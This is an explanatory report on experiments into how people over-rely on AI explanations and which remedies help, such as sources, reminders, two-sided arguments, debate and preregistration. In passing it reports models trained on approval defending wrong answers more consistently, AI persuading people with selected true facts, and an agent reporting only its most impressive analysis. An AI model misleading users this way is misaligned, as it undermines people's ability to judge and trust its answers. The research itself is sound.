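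In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which 204 people judged whether arguments about divisive social issues were logically valid. Participants recognized flawed arguments more accurately when the AI asked questions than when it explained its verdict or gave no feedback. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people more inclined to check other sources.

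This result fits the finding that the illusion of explanatory depth weakens when people have to explain something themselves. But the AI in the experiment was always right, so the experiment didn't test overreliance on wrong advice. An AI that misjudged an argument could ask a misleading question, and people might take it as a hint.

Recognizing bad logic would also protect people from only some false explanations. In their later experiment with headlines, Danry and colleagues found that logically invalid explanations were less persuasive. They recommend teaching people to recognize bad reasoning, but did not test such teaching. It would not help with the explanation that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook, because its logic was valid and its factual claim was false.

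### Making checking easier

People are more likely to check an answer when checking takes little effort, and links to sources can reduce that effort. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 US adults, who answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from Theta, with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

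| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already thought. Explanations led participants to follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources on their own led them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

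The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. When Theta was right half the time, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer 69% correctly with sources alone and 74% with both.

People clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, depending on the condition. When Theta gave no explanation, sources added an average of 30 seconds to the time people spent if its answer was wrong, compared with 11 seconds if it was right. This suggests that some people noticed a conflict and investigated. Others may have found the links reassuring without opening them. When Theta was wrong, sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though about two-thirds of those answers were wrong.

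The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate. Links to irrelevant or invented sources would protect people less.

An explanation can also reveal a mistake by contradicting itself. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did this. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. However, the researchers did not add the contradictions at random, and with only three such questions, other differences between the questions could explain the result.

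Software could highlight contradictions for users, but these may become rarer as models improve. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made a model's defences of wrong answers more consistent.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies directly. Their 400 participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Some saw ordinary advice with reasons. Others saw one of three altered versions:

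- The same advice with a reminder to verify it.
- The same advice with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- An argument for the answer that did not state the answer itself.

The table shows the results for two difficult questions from the US law school admission test. It covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Type of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
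|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 56% |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

People rejected more wrong advice in all three altered versions, though the result for the reminder was borderline (p = 0.05). Highlighting and leaving out the answer also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice, but these decreases were not statistically significant. The reminder, a single sentence that takes little effort to add, had the best overall result, but the accuracy of people's final answers did not differ significantly between ordinary advice and any of the altered versions.

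The reminder did not clearly help in the second task, which was to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Use of helpful advice also fell most clearly in this task. When the AI showed its calculation but left out the final figure, the share of people who ignored unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%, but the share who made any use of helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. People also took much longer to work through the advice.

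A reminder that appears under every answer may soon lose its effect. Bo and colleagues compare this to "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore frequent false alarms. Their participants typically finished in under ten minutes, which is too short to test for it.

Highlighting words that a language model gives a low probability can flag facts that are certain, because the probability may be low only because several synonyms would fit. The highlights also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful overall. Showing how uncertain the whole prediction is may be more useful. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people made better decisions with this information than with the prediction alone.

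### Showing a rival account

A reader who sees only one explanation has nothing to compare it with. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing arguments for both sides would help. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the explanations using passages from Wikipedia.

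| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy when the one-sided explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Showing people arguments for both sides instead of a one-sided explanation raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. On these figures, two-sided arguments lead to more correct judgements only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time, and in the experiment it was right on 78% of the claims.

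This drawback grows as AI systems improve. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, two-sided arguments would prevent about one mistake in every 100 judgements and cause about 13. They would be worthwhile only if believing a wrong answer did at least 13 times as much harm as doubting a right one. These numbers are only rough estimates because they come from groups of 16.

Wikipedia passages reduced accuracy less, but people took two and a half minutes per claim with them, compared with one minute with an explanation. People shown both took slightly longer still and were not significantly more accurate than people shown either alone.

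The two-sided arguments worked partly because GPT-3.5 was bad at defending falsehoods. In 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgements, they said that both arguments had reached the same answer. For example, when the model had to support the false claim that only one original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* existed as a verified prop, readers noticed that its argument acknowledged more than one. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so people might find it harder to choose between the arguments.

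In a fuller version of this idea, known as AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and respond to each other while a person judges. Supporters hope that a false argument will be easier to expose than to defend. The evidence from simpler versions is mixed. In an experiment where people checked AI answers, showing them arguments for both answers again improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but had no overall advantage.

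Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory suggests that a debate will fail if the judge goes by fit and the false story fits better than the truth. In the example of the entrepreneur with two failures followed by three successes, the false story fits five times as well as the truth, so a debater who only presents the true account will lose. A better reply is that the opponent chose the date of the change after seeing the results. The theory's receivers ignore this point, but a rebuttal could bring it to a real judge's attention, which presenting two separate arguments side by side may not do.

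A rival account can also start from what the user is likely to think. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of how the AI's reasoning differed from a likely human answer. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary ones did, without reducing their accuracy. In the theory's terms, they address the default interpretation directly. However, the system has to guess what the user believes, and a wrong guess could make the comparison irrelevant.

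### Testing a story on new data

A story's fit to the data is much better evidence if the storyteller had not seen the data. Suppose the entrepreneur launches five more startups. Each account of the first five can then be tested on how well it predicts the new results. The true account estimates one constant success rate from all five earlier results, while the false story estimates the current rate from only the three successes after the supposed change.

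If three of the new startups succeed and two fail, the probabilities of that particular sequence are

- True account: ∫₀¹ θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ dθ ÷ ∫₀¹ θ³(1 − θ)² dθ = 60/2,310 ≈ 2.6%
- False story: ∫₀¹ θ⁶(1 − θ)² dθ ÷ ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 4/252 ≈ 1.6%

The same method gives the results for other numbers of successes:

| Successes in the next five startups | True account: constant rate | False story: "this time is different" |
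|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 4.5% | 0.8% |

The true account now fits better unless at least four of the new startups succeed. The investor has to leave the old results out of the score. If three new startups succeed and the investor scores both accounts on all ten startups, old and new, the false story still fits three times as well as the true one, because it benefits from a date chosen in hindsight.

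One test can still mislead the investor. Under the true account, there is a 35% chance that at least four of the next five startups will succeed. If that happened, the investor would have more reason to believe the false story and would need to see more startups to correct the mistake.

A persuader can also respond to bad results with a new story, for example by claiming that the entrepreneur lost focus after the seventh startup. The test therefore works only if someone records the original story before the new results arrive. Researchers do this through preregistration, which protects best when nobody has seen the data yet.

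Checking results on fresh data can help a lot. In the simulated employment programme, the effects GPT-6-Luna reported almost always disappeared when Gunsilius and colleagues ran its chosen analyses on new data.

When there are no new data, a full list of the analyses tried also helps. Suppose an agent checks 18 independent results and reports the most impressive one. If readers know about all 18, they can require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.003, instead of 0.05. This lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 60% to about 5%. The stricter standard will miss some real effects, and it works only if the agent's operator discloses the whole search.

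These methods suit research better than everyday questions. Someone who asks an assistant why the stock market fell yesterday cannot rerun the day to test the answer. They can ask what the explanation predicts for next month and what evidence would count against it, but they would have to remember the prediction and check it.

### Changing what the AI system provides

Developers can also try to make AI systems produce fewer misleading explanations. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate helped, but it could still mislead people with selected true facts. Corrective conversations can undo the damage only after someone notices the error. Reducing sycophancy would help with false claims that users already believe but not with mistakes the system makes on its own.

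A simpler option is to show only the prediction, without an explanation. People may lose little from this in tasks like those Marusich and colleagues studied, where written explanations increased reliance but not accuracy. But removing explanations everywhere would be a mistake, because radiologists were more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with a diagnosis alone, and a student often needs the explanation more than the answer.

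### Which remedies have the best evidence

Testing stories on new data has the strongest support, because the argument for it follows from basic probability and does not depend on how people respond to a particular screen design. Reporting every analysis has similar support where operators can be trusted to do so. Both mainly protect people who produce or read research.

For users of AI assistants, links to good sources have the best evidence. In a fairly large, preregistered experiment, they led people to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The instruction to be accurate also has good evidence, from preregistered experiments with hundreds of people. But this evidence comes from comparing separate experiments, and it concerns an AI that researchers had told to persuade.

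Cognitive forcing ranks next. It clearly helped people resist wrong advice about meals, but did not improve their overall accuracy. Two-sided arguments had a large effect on wrong answers, but were tested on very small groups with an old model. The evidence for reminders and highlighted words is weaker because their effects varied between tasks. AI-framed questions rank last as a remedy for overreliance because their experiment never gave people wrong advice. The questions about a plan's assumptions need a clearer test before they can be ranked.

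The experiments on cognitive forcing, sources, reminders, highlighted words and two-sided arguments all used online participants. The sessions on forcing and sources took about 15 minutes, and those on reminders and highlights about 10. Sessions this short cannot show whether people would keep opening source links after an assistant had been right many times in a row. Microsoft warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.
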